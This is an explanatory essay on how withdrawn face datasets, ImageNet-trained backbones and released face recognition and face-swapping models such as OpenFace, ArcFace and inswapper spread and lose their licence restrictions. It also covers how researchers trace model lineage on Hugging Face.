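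Some of the 2020 papers must report work begun before the withdrawal, so the count overstates new use. On the other hand, the team could not find every derivative or paper, and in 42 cases across the three datasets Peng could not tell which version a paper had used. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post about the same research, reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and came out after the takedown. These figures show that use of the data continued after the withdrawal, but not how many papers there would have been if the files had stayed up, so the withdrawal may still have reduced use.

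Even researchers with no interest in surveillance have a strong reason to find a copy of a withdrawn benchmark, because they test new methods on the same images as earlier work to show an improvement. After DukeMTMC was withdrawn, a student writing a thesis on re-identification asked on Reddit for a copy, complaining that all the papers on the problem used it.

### Models trained on the withdrawn faces

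Almost half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 were through models trained on it. Someone who downloads a face recognition network can use it to compare faces without having the photographs it was trained on, and deleting those photographs later doesn't change the network. The network is also a much smaller file to copy than millions of photographs.

Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, including several versions of ArcFace, a popular face recognition method. Twenty still offered the models in 2021. Only three had kept a non-commercial term. The team describes the other 18 as carrying commercial licences, but its own list shows only nine with a permissive licence (seven MIT, one Apache 2.0 and one BSD). The other nine had dropped the non-commercial term but had no licence, which normally means that others don't have permission to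 use the work commercially. The lack of a licence may not have mattered much to developers looking for a working model.

| Released files | Examined | Kept a non-commercial term | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets derived from DukeMTMC | 4 | 4 | None |
| Datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M | 7 | 4 | 3 without the term |
| Repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 21 | 3 | 9 permissive, 9 with no licence |
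| Repositories with models trained on ImageNet | 12 | 3 | 6 permissive, 3 with no licence |

The numbers are small, but the wording of the licences could plausibly explain the differences. DukeMTMC's licence required people to share derivatives under the same terms, and all four derived datasets were shared that way. Microsoft's licence prohibited passing on the data or derivatives, so anyone who did was already ignoring it, and it was unclear whether a trained model counted as a derivative. Microsoft removed the licence along with the website, and by 2021 Peng and colleagues could find it only in a web archive. The withdrawal had therefore made the restriction harder to discover, while the data and models remained easy to get.

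### ImageNet's terms and the weights in software libraries

ImageNet's creators never withdrew it, but they allow its pictures to be used only for non-commercial research and education. Keras and PyTorch, two of the most widely used software libraries for building neural networks, nevertheless supply networks already trained on ImageNet under licences that permit commercial use. An engineer who loads ResNet-50 from PyTorch to sort lorries from vans may never see or agree to ImageNet's terms.

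Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which people asked whether they could sell products built on models trained with non-commercial data. One commenter said that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A PyTorch representative said the project's lawyers had advised that the weights might be different enough from the pictures for commercial use, but called it "a subjective matter of comfort". A Keras representative, who noted that this was not legal advice, wrote that trained weights generally have their own licence and do not inherit the dataset's.

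Fourteen discussions are anecdotal evidence, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and cannot show how many products contain these weights. The libraries' distribution of the weights is much firmer evidence. Whatever a court might decide, a company that would clearly break the terms by training on ImageNet can get practically the same result by downloading a trained network. The research-only rule may have persuaded a few cautious firms to pay for other training pictures, and the people who asked about it were presumably worried. But it did little to limit everyone else's use of backbones trained on ImageNet.

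LFW had no terms of use for its first twelve years. It consists of news photographs from the web and tests whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. The best reported accuracy on the version of the test that allows outside training data rose from 84.5 per cent in 2010 to 99.9 per cent by 2021. Commercial systems produced only three of the 38 results added to the public results page before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A disclaimer added to the website in 2019 warned that the test could not show that an algorithm was suitable for any commercial purpose. It had no legal force, and Peng and colleagues still found four companies that advertised their scores. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (November 2026) continued to describe LFW as a key benchmark. The danger here is that a buyer may take a high score on news photographs as proof that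 a system will work on a street camera.

### What the withdrawals may have changed

Besides removing files, withdrawing a dataset can persuade people to stop using it, but only if they hear about the withdrawal. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compared six cases in which creators had removed all or part of a dataset. (Deprecating a dataset means declaring that people should no longer use it.) Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures with many offensive labels, asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test sets based on Tiny Images, still remained in use. The paper proposed a standard report for each removal, permanent identifiers for datasets, and a central register where researchers could check a dataset's status. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better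 Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard process.

In 2020 a reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that a paper on re-identification relied heavily on the withdrawn dataset DukeMTMC. The conference's *Meta Review* (2020) records that an ethics panel then recommended against using the dataset in any accepted paper. Such advice could lead to a conditional acceptance, which NeurIPS (2020) describes as a rare step reserved for papers with ethical problems. That October, Ge and colleagues (2020) posted a revised version, *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID*, whose abstract reports results on two other datasets. This is the clearest case of a withdrawal affecting particular researchers, although it depended on a reviewer knowing about the withdrawal.

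In November 2021, CVPR (2021) added a rule that reviewers should give "very close scrutiny" to the use of withdrawn datasets, naming DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples, but should not reject a paper for that reason alone. Reviewers also may not insist that authors test their method on such a dataset, which addresses the pressure to use the same benchmark as everyone else. The first version allowed an exception to this second part, but CVPR's 2026 guidelines do not. The conference's ethics guidance is stricter and says that DukeMTMC-ReID should not appear in submissions at all, wording that ICCV's *Ethics Guidelines* repeated for 2023. An author who reads both CVPR documents could reasonably be unsure whether using the dataset is banned or only discouraged.

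Other researchers adopted the norm without a reviewer requiring it. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a collection of about a hundred vision tasks, left out every dataset known to have been withdrawn and promised to remove any that creators withdrew later. Some newer re-identification datasets also avoid the original complaint about consent. For *Towards Anytime Retrieval* (2025), each volunteer signed an agreement to release the pictures for academic research.

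Researchers continued to use withdrawn datasets. *MSConv* (2025) trained a face recognition network on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and described it as widely used in recent years. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) names DukeMTMC as one of the two most common datasets in the work it covers, though some of that work may predate the dataset's withdrawal. These examples do not show whether use has risen or fallen since 2020. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets and found no machine learning systems that used them. This result deserves little weight because a search by dataset name will miss a repository called "InsightFace_Pytorch", which is on Peng and colleagues' list of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

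Even if every laboratory had stopped using Microsoft's withdrawn data, face recognition might not have been held back for long. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) reports training on MS1MV3, which is derived from Microsoft's data and has about 5.8 million images of 93,000 people, and on WebFace42M, which has 42 million images of 2 million people. A laboratory that avoids Microsoft's data can therefore use a public set with about seven times as many images.

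Specialised datasets may not even be useful for re-identification. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) summarises experiments with eight network designs on three tests of pedestrian tracking. Training on re-identification data gave no improvement over a general pretrained network. The trained networks had largely learned to match the colour of people's clothes, and different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. If the result holds for deployed systems, withdrawing such datasets does little to hinder anyone who wants to track people, because an ordinary released backbone works as well. The main argument for keeping the datasets online would also no longer hold.

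Having fewer copies in circulation would benefit the people in the pictures regardless of the effect on the technology, but they have little means of bringing that about. People can check whether they are in MS-Celeb-1M because it comes with names, and a cleaned list of 94,682 identities was still on GitHub when Harvey wrote. The students in DukeMTMC have no such list. Even people who find their own faces cannot remove them from copies that strangers have downloaded.

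### Newer licences that try to bind derivatives

Peng and colleagues advise dataset creators to state whether their terms cover trained models. They point to the Montreal Data License, a 2019 proposal that lets creators set conditions for models as well as data. They also recommend that creators control who gets access. *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025) took a similar approach. It blurred the faces, deleted the raw footage and required users to sign an agreement that rules out commercial use.

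*Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) introduced i-CIR, a dataset with a licence intended to prevent surveillance. The dataset is used to test searches that combine a picture with a few words, such as a photograph of the Temple of Poseidon and the phrase "at sunset". It contains about 750,000 images from the LAION collection of web pictures and covers 202 landmarks, products, fictional characters and other objects. The team pixelated the faces it detected. The licence allows only non-commercial use, forbids biometric and privacy-invasive applications, and requires anyone who builds on the dataset to pass on the same restrictions. The team reserves the right to revoke access and offers a form for reporting misuse.

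These terms close a gap in DukeMTMC's licence, which prohibited only commercial use, so a military university could use the dataset without violating the licence. All four derived datasets kept that licence. The surveillance ban may be easier to lose, though, because Psomas and colleagues use the same standard Creative Commons licence as the Duke team, and its text does not mention surveillance. Someone who copies only the licence's abbreviation to a new repository will omit the ban.

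Psomas and colleagues concede that "a determined adversary could ignore license terms", and say that they aim to apply every reasonable control available to a dataset's creators. They can revoke access to stop further downloads from their own site, but they cannot recover copies already downloaded. They also recognise that someone could take a method that performed well on i-CIR and train it on faces or number plates. They again rely on the licence, which offers the least protection in this case because a company can read about the method in a paper and train it on its own pictures without downloading i-CIR or accepting its terms.

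## Which models on Hugging Face derive from which

Peng and colleagues had to search GitHub and read papers to find models trained on withdrawn face datasets. On Hugging Face, people who upload an adapted model can name the original on its page, and researchers have used scripts to collect these declarations into family trees. The trees show which models people build on and how licences change from a model to its derivatives, but they include only derivatives that someone published and chose to label.

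### How the hub records descent

A model's page on the hub usually has a model card, a text file with structured fields at the top. The optional "base_model" field names the model or models from which the upload derives. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds of derivative. A fine-tune is the base model after further training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model. A quantised copy stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The site infers the kind of derivative, and the uploader can correct it.

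None of the four categories covers distillation, which copies no weights. Developers also tend to release different sizes of a model as separate originals, so the record does not connect them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) identified 33,870 models listed as sources for others, of which 1,612 were no longer on the site. A deleted copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 accounted for 3,038 broken references.

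Download counts are a poor record of how models are used. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files, by default a small configuration file that accompanies the weights. The count includes requests that check the file without fetching it, and the site collects no information from users for the count. A camera maker that downloads a model once and copies it onto 10,000 devices therefore adds one download, while a test server that reloads the model every night can add hundreds a year.

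A model's download count also omits downloads of its derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own, and they propose adding the two together. The sum is a better measure of reach, but it doesn't show how much the original mattered, since many users of its descendants might otherwise have downloaded a derivative of some other model.

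### Family trees of vision models

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg collected the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. In their snapshot, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children (models derived directly from it). A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and the cards of about 30 per cent of derivatives contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A derivative's page therefore often gives little information about what the model is for.

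Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face have a declared parent model. They used the declared links to compare the shapes of the family trees of vision and language models.

| | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original | Over 96% | 55% |
| Five or more steps from the original | Not reported | Over 5% |
| Quantised copies | Under 0.15% | Common |
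| Merges | Rare | About 35 times as common as in vision |

Developers of vision recognition models almost always fine-tune the whole network, while those who modify image generators mostly publish adapters. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that vision researchers prefer to move to a new base model, whereas language researchers keep refining existing derivatives. Uploaders may also name the famous backbone and leave out a lesser-known model in between. If the record is accurate, tracing a declared vision derivative is fairly easy, because most derivatives of a backbone such as Meta's DINO will name it directly.

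Horwitz and colleagues attribute the lack of quantised vision models to their small size, which makes compression less necessary. But such models may be scarce only among those people upload, since an engineer who compresses an object detector to fit the chip in a camera has little reason to publish the result.

### Licences that disappear between model and application

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found a change in 14.98 per cent, or about 48,000. They then ordered the twenty most common licences to best match the direction of these changes, and the resulting order fits 84 per cent of them. The first eight licences all restrict use in some way, and include those of the Gemma and Llama language models, two use-based licences from the RAIL family and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The later ones are mostly permissive or require derivatives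 to stay open, although two of the last eight still restrict use. The remaining 85 per cent of links kept the same licence, but this is weak evidence of how well restrictions last, because many parents had a permissive licence to begin with.

Restrictions are much more likely to disappear when a developer builds a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) linked datasets to models through the hub's metadata, then searched GitHub for code that loads those models. They found 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and could classify all three licences in 87,639 of them. Licences written for AI models, including those that forbid surveillance, carried over from model to application in only 4.2 per cent of cases, while in 77.9 per cent the application had a permissive licence. By contrast, permissive terms on a dataset reached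 the application in 95.1 per cent of cases.

The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7.1 per cent of those on the hub. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 audit did not have this limitation. They found that 0.4 per cent of applications kept an AI-specific licence and 6.7 per cent kept a non-commercial one. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but the restrictions were nearly always gone in both.

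For vision models, licence restrictions can be lost as early as the step from training data to model. ImageNet's terms allow only research use, but Facebook's ConvNeXt, a network trained on it, carries an Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't include that restriction. In the 2026 study, models trained on ImageNet end up in 1,709 applications. The study lists ImageNet as having no declared licence because it relies on licence labels and treats entries such as "other" as unknown.

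An application's licence normally covers its own code, so these figures do not mean that over 95 per cent of developers broke a licence. If the program fetches the model from Hugging Face when it runs, the developer has not redistributed the weights, and the model's terms presumably still apply to whoever runs it. The number of conflicts an audit finds also depends heavily on its legal assumptions. For example, the 2025 audit's conflict rate falls from 35.5 per cent to 3.2 per cent under a European Commission compatibility table that has no rules for AI licences. The team's software could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts by suggesting another licence for the application, which points to carelessness more than deliberate breach. Still, someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn of a ban on surveillance in the model's terms.

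Even permissive licences could help trace models, because MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its copyright notice. If developers complied, a product's notices would list many of the models inside it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text. Where a model did have the right documents, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved its notice. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications met the requirements for their own code, so their developers mostly know how to document a licence.

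### Recovering a parent that nobody declared

When the uploader names no parent, comparing weights can often identify one. The units within a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. Two networks trained separately on the same pictures will therefore arrange similar features in different orders, and their weights will not match. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the fine-tuned model keeps the parent's order.

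Horwitz and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They first compute the distance between every pair of models *i* and *j* of the same design by subtracting one set of weights from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²

A small distance between two models suggests a common origin, so the method groups models into families by distance, then searches each family for the most plausible parent of each model. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. The method uses upload dates for that, because the parent was uploaded first in 99.73 per cent of the recorded parent–child pairs examined.

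Suppose three models have the same design and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three weights each.

| Model | Weights | Uploaded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, −1.20, 0.80 | January |
| B | 0.53, −1.16, 0.80 | March |
| C | 0.53, −1.14, 0.82 | June |

The distance between A and B is 0.03² + 0.04² + 0² = 0.0025. The distance between B and C is 0.0008, and the distance between A and C is 0.0049. An unrelated network with weights of −0.90, 0.30 and 1.10 would be 4.30 from A, nearly 900 times the distance between A and C. A, B and C therefore almost certainly belong to one family.

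The two shortest distances are between A and B and between B and C, so B is in the middle. Three histories fit this pattern: A led to B, which led to C; C led to B, which led to A; or B led to both A and C. The upload dates make the first more likely.

However, B and C could be siblings. If someone fine-tuned A twice on the same pictures with slightly different settings, the two results might well be closer to each other than to A. Horwitz and colleagues address this by checking whether a model's nearest relatives in weights are also its nearest in time. If so, they assume that the models are successive versions and choose the closest earlier one as the parent. Otherwise they assume that the models are siblings and choose the oldest of the near relatives. In the example, C's parent is B under the first rule and A under the second. The check needs more than three models, because with only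 two relatives to compare, the correlation between distance in weights and distance in time is always perfect, whether positive or negative.

Identical uploads are all the same distance from any given other model, so the procedure keeps one as a possible parent and assumes that the others have no children. It makes the same assumption for quantised copies, which is correct for 99.41 per cent of those on record. In vision, engineers sometimes train only a new last layer and leave the backbone unchanged. The distance between the backbones is then exactly zero, which is excellent evidence of where the backbone came from but does not show the order of the models that share it.

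In three model families with known parents, the method correctly identified the parent for 78.9 per cent of models derived from a small Qwen language model, 80.4 per cent of those from a small Llama model and 85.1 per cent of those from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. For the Stable Diffusion models, an earlier weight-based method was correct for 50.5 per cent, and assigning every model to the most common parent was correct for 36.8 per cent.

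These results come from models with a documented history, and models with undeclared origins may be harder to trace. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units, which makes the distance large without affecting how the model works. Laufer and colleagues also note that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and assigned that date to every model already on the site. These dates therefore can't show which of two older models came first, which makes it harder to trace the vision backbones of the 2010s.

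### Methods for proving descent

An owner who suspects that a particular model derives from theirs needs stronger evidence than a small distance. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test that looks at both the weights and the models' behaviour. From the weights of the claimed parent (*P*), the suspected child (*C*) and the parent before its own training (0), they construct a third network:

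*w*_Δ = *w*₀ + *w*_P − *w*_C

This network is meant to capture what the parent learned and the child has lost or altered. If the child is an exact copy, the last two terms cancel and only the untrained network remains. The team then gives all three networks the same test inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. For image classifiers, these inputs lie near the boundary between two categories. If *C* comes from *P*, the numbers for *C* and the constructed network should together approximately match those for *P*.

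Shang and colleagues report reliable results for classifiers, image generators and language models, even when someone tries to disguise a model's origin. But their test assumes a trusted authority that has the weights of both models, plus the parent's starting weights and test inputs from the owner. They suggest that the authority could obtain the suspect's weights through a legal complaint, which might work against a company that sells a copied model but is unlikely to work against a foreign army. Their theorem shows that a true child must pass the test, but not that every model that passes is a child, so the case against a suspect depends on how rarely unrelated models pass in experiments.

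*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers descent without using the models' weights. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the examples used in each round of fine-tuning. A child model inherits its parent's improvement on earlier tasks and adds one of its own, which shows which model came first. In tests on 25 small family trees that the team built, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when it had the actual training examples. Random guessing in a tree of seven models would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

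The method normally starts from a known original model, although Ogawa and colleagues also give a procedure for estimating an unknown one. The investigator must know every task the models were fine-tuned for, and the tree must have no missing models and no merges. Few model families on Hugging Face meet these conditions. The method was developed for text, so a vision version would need a comparable measure, perhaps the probabilities that a classifier assigns to known training pictures.

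### How far 16,977 flagged models spread

Models also spread in ways other than through child models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database listed as unsafe, for example because the file could run hidden code when loaded. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, checked which of the matching projects produce software packages, read the "base_model" tags, and looked for the names in the code of Spaces, small applications hosted on Hugging Face.

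| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared parents | 3,765 (22.2%) | 530 parent models |
| Recorded children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 child models |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

The number of these models that appear in someone's code is nearly 28 times the number that have a recorded derivative, so counting only derivatives would miss most of the visible reuse. The recorded derivatives are concentrated among a few parent models. The object detector YOLO11 has 100 of them, about a quarter of the total.

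A model's name in a file is weaker evidence of use than a derivative is. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences in 350 projects, is a tiny image generator with random weights that exists to test software. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined Python files that mention a model and confirmed that in 167,959 of 194,674 projects (86 per cent) the code loads a model. Nguyen and colleagues did not limit their search to Python, so their share of irrelevant matches may be higher.

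These percentages may not hold for the hub as a whole, because the sample contains only models that a scanner flagged, and those may differ from others in age, file format and popularity. The share with a declared parent is not far from the figure of under 30 per cent in Horwitz and colleagues' broader survey, but there is no similar figure to compare with the 0.8 per cent that have a recorded child. That percentage may be much too low for well-known backbones, which people choose because they are good to build on.

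### Why police, military and corporate use is missing

People can use and modify open-weight models without oversight by the original developer, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A police force that wants to search its photographs can download a backbone, fine-tune it on its own servers and use it for years without uploading anything. Hugging Face's public counter will show at most a few more downloads. The licence normally doesn't require the force to publish its model, since the duties to keep notices or pass on terms mostly apply to those who distribute a model. An army also has reason not to publish, because a model trained on secret images could reveal what the army is looking for, and a company may not want to help its competitors.

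Horwitz and colleagues write that private collections in companies and laboratories contain many more models than the public sites do. Nobody has a reliable ratio of private to public models, and it likely varies a lot by field, so the public figures can't be scaled up to estimate total use. A backbone with 500 public derivatives for medical images and two for surveillance may still have more users in surveillance. Public records also omit use that never went through the hub, such as when an engineer loads a ResNet-50 from PyTorch.

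The undercount makes it especially hard to judge the effect of licence restrictions. Someone who uses a model for a purpose its licence forbids has good reason not to name it as the parent, or not to publish the derivative at all. If a model with a surveillance ban has fewer recorded surveillance derivatives than an unrestricted one, the ban may have deterred people from building them, or it may only have deterred people from declaring them.

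## Released face recognition and face-swapping models

Evidence of how three released face models were later used appears outside Hugging Face's model family trees, in licence pages, program files and journalism. OpenFace and ArcFace recognise faces. Inswapper, which depends on ArcFace, puts one person's face onto a picture of another. OpenFace's developers asked users to respect privacy, and ArcFace's developers limited its weights to research. Inswapper's developers released its weights and later steered users towards a hosted service.

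### How two photographs match

A face recognition program finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth always sit in about the same place. A network turns the aligned face into an embedding, usually scaled to have length 1. OpenFace's embeddings contain 128 numbers, and those of ArcFace models typically contain 512. To compare two faces, the program adds up the squared differences between their embeddings and reports a match if the total is below a threshold the operator has chosen.

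Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, that a street camera's picture gave (0.60, 0.80, 0.00), and that the threshold was 0.30.

| Stored photograph | Embedding | Squared distance from the camera picture | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Beth | 0.48, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Carla | 0.00, 0.60, 0.80 | 1.04 | No |

Beth's distance is 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.60² = 0.40. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.50, Beth would match as well. A higher threshold matches more bad photographs of the right person, but also more photographs of strangers.

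The network can recognise people who were not in its training data because it has learned which features distinguish faces in general. Anyone with a copy can add a new person by running one photograph through it and storing the resulting embedding, a list of 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, each embedding takes up 2,048 bytes, so the embeddings of 10 million photographs fit into about 20 gigabytes. Comparing a new face with all of them takes about 5 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in seconds. People can therefore use the same released file to unlock one person's phone or to search a country's driving licence photographs.

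False matches also increase with the size of the collection. If one comparison in a million between different people falls below the threshold, a search of 10 million photographs returns about ten strangers, and a search of 30 billion returns about 30,000. Operators of large systems have to set a much stricter threshold or have a person choose from the closest candidates.

### OpenFace and the origins of Clearview AI

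OpenFace began as an open version of FaceNet, a face recognition network that Google researchers described at CVPR in June 2015. FaceNet trains on three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusts its weights until the matching pair is closer together than the non-matching pair by a set margin. The paper explained this method, but Google kept its pictures and weights private. By 15 October, The Next Web (2015) had reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built the open version using public photographs.

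Outsiders caught up more slowly than the delay of about four months suggests. The Carnegie Mellon team had far fewer training pictures than the large companies. It warned that open systems still lagged behind the best private ones, but believed that OpenFace was the most accurate open-source program on the standard LFW test. Publishing the method had been enough for others to build a weaker substitute that anyone could download.

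*OpenFace* (Amos, Ludwiczuk and colleagues, 2016) released its code and trained models under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team's own aim was to help people with cognitive impairments make sense of their surroundings. Amos, the library's main author, wrote in its introduction that the team did not support its use in "applications that violate privacy and security". The licence did not prohibit such uses, so a company that ignored the request did not breach it.

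In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), a book about Clearview AI, *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill writes that the company's co-founder Hoan Ton-That began with OpenFace. OpenFace had been available for more than a year when Clearview launched its app in 2017, and Ton-That would not have needed anyone's permission to use it. Ton-That, the person best placed to know, also eventually agreed to an interview with Hill, according to the *New Statesman*'s review of the book. These details make the account credible, but independent confirmation would require early code or company records.

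If Hill is right, Clearview's use of OpenFace in its first experiments counts as documented use, step 3 of the evidence scale. That rating does not cover the product Clearview sold later. A start-up can replace its recognition network without customers noticing, and has a strong reason to when the library's own developers say it is behind the state of the art.

Clearview's main contribution was the collection of photographs to search. The Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy civil liberties* (2023) puts it at 30 billion pictures, scraped from social media without users' consent. At 2,048 bytes each, the embeddings alone would fill about 61 terabytes. A search needs such a collection to identify a stranger, and no released model comes with one. Regulators in Europe and Australia fined Clearview over privacy. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that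 interviewed Hill, Clearview's users included law enforcement, billionaires and businesses.

A stricter licence on OpenFace would probably have delayed Clearview very little. OpenFace may have made the first prototype cheaper, which matters to a founder with little money, but Ton-That could have tried another open library or had an engineer rebuild FaceNet from the paper, as the Carnegie Mellon team had done. Google, Amazon and Facebook did not lack recognition software. According to the New Statesman, they had held back this kind of search for strangers because they considered it too dangerous. That left the market open to a company willing to scrape the photographs.

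### ArcFace and the price of a commercial licence

In 2019 Jiankang Deng, Jia Guo and colleagues published ArcFace, a more demanding way to train a face recognition network. During training, the last layer has one reference direction for each person in the dataset. For each photograph, the network measures the angle *θ* between the embedding and the right person's direction. Ordinary training would score the photograph by cos *θ*, which is highest when the two point the same way. ArcFace adds a penalty angle *m* for the right person only:

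score = *s* · cos(*θ* + *m*)

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and *m* is typically 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A photograph 40 degrees from the right direction would normally have a cosine of 0.77. ArcFace's penalty increases the angle to 69 degrees, which lowers the cosine to 0.36. To get back to 0.77, the network has to bring the photograph within about 11 degrees of the right direction. This training groups photographs of the same person tightly and leaves wider gaps between people, so a single threshold works for faces the network has never seen. The developer discards the reference directions after training, so the released weights contain no list of the people in the dataset.

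Guo and Deng also maintain InsightFace, which distributes ArcFace. According to a copy of InsightFace's front page from about mid-2023, kept by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the code has an MIT licence. However, the training data and every model trained on them are for non-commercial research only, including models that the project's Python package downloads automatically. Developers who install the package can therefore receive weights under a different licence from the code, much as PyTorch users receive backbones trained on ImageNet.

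The page also links to 15 third-party versions of ArcFace for different programming tools. A company that wants to avoid the research-only weights can use any suitable version to train a network on its own photographs. It can also easily ignore the restriction, since most of the repositories in Peng and colleagues' survey of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M had dropped the non-commercial term.

InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* offers commercial licences for the same packages that researchers get free, including buffalo_l, a popular bundle that finds and recognises faces. The company reports 20.5 million downloads of its Python package, but that figure counts downloads of the software, not necessarily of the model weights. Its example uses include identity checks for a financial firm and access control for buildings. These are anonymised scenarios based on typical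 customers, so they do not show that any particular organisation runs ArcFace.

These terms restrict who may use ArcFace without paying, but security firms can still become paying customers. The terms were not designed to prevent surveillance, and the company itself sells a recognition server that can search a database of faces and continuously monitor the kind of video streams that security cameras send. Another of its products recognises people by their bodies when no face match is available.

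State researchers obtained the free weights. In December 2022, Brogan updated two buffalo_l files, one of them the recognition network, in *faro_model_zoo*, a repository on the servers of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. This is stronger evidence than a citation, because the laboratory had the weights themselves. It does not show that a government agency identified anyone with them, and research at a national laboratory may well comply with the licence. For recognition, the best-documented link is still step 2, the many derivatives that others have published. ArcFace's clearest use in finished software is in face-swapping programs.

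### Inswapper's partial withdrawal

Inswapper takes a picture to alter and a photograph of the person whose face should appear in it. The ArcFace network in buffalo_l turns the photograph into an embedding. A second network then redraws the face in the picture with the new identity but the original expression, pose and lighting, and the program pastes the result back. According to the project's instructions, embeddings from any other recognition network give abnormal results. A program therefore also needs the ArcFace weights, or an exact equivalent, to run inswapper properly.

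Older face-swapping methods needed many pictures of a person and a long training run for each new face. Inswapper needs one picture and no training, according to InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025). Its main limitation is its output of only 128 by 128 pixels, which looks blurred in a large photograph.

The project's own pages give most of the chronology.

| Date | What the project did |
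|---|---|
| 22 September 2022 | Announced an online face-swapping demonstration |
| 28 November 2022 | Announced face swapping with a single line of code in its Python package |
| 1 April 2023 | Moved the demonstration to a bot on the chat service Discord |
| Undated | Marked the Python example "temporarily removed" and sent users to Discord |
| By 11 August 2024 | Declared the model and example no longer maintained, and recommended its paid product, Picsi.Ai |

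InsightFace's pages show that it withdrew inswapper more slowly and less completely than accounts often suggest. It still directed readers to download the weights from Google Drive when it announced that it had removed the example, and again when it later announced that it had stopped maintaining the model. The personal blog thebiglaskowski claims that the developers removed the file from GitHub because spammers overwhelmed the demonstration, but the project's notices don't confirm that reason. The developers also had a commercial motive, since they were sending people to a service that they controlled and could charge for.

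Popular programs were built on the inswapper file while InsightFace was pulling back from its open release. InsightFace says inswapper "sparked the development" of Roop, a one-click face swapper, and names ReActor and FaceFusion as related programs. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of such tools, dates Roop to 25 June 2023 and FaceFusion to 20 August 2023, so both were in circulation within five months of the move to Discord. iperov, the developer of the live video program DeepFaceLive, added a module called "Face Swap (Insight)".

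File hashes provide unusually firm evidence for part of this lineage. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, a 64-character code computed from its contents. Two different files have practically no chance of sharing one. CountFloyd uploaded an inswapper file described as the one then used by roop-unleashed, a successor to Roop. A copy uploaded by another user, smegmarip, has the same hash and the same size of 554,253,681 bytes, so the two files are identical. This puts inswapper at step 3 for roop-unleashed, and anyone who installs the program could raise that to step 4 by checking the hash of the file on their own disk. The same evidence counts for ArcFace, because inswapper needs its embeddings.

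### What the licence stopped

Hugging Face disabled at least one copy of inswapper. Its notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, cites the original author's request for removal and the lack of a specified licence for redistributing the weights on the project's GitHub page. The lack of permission to share the model was therefore enough, and the author didn't have to show that anyone had used it commercially or to harm someone.

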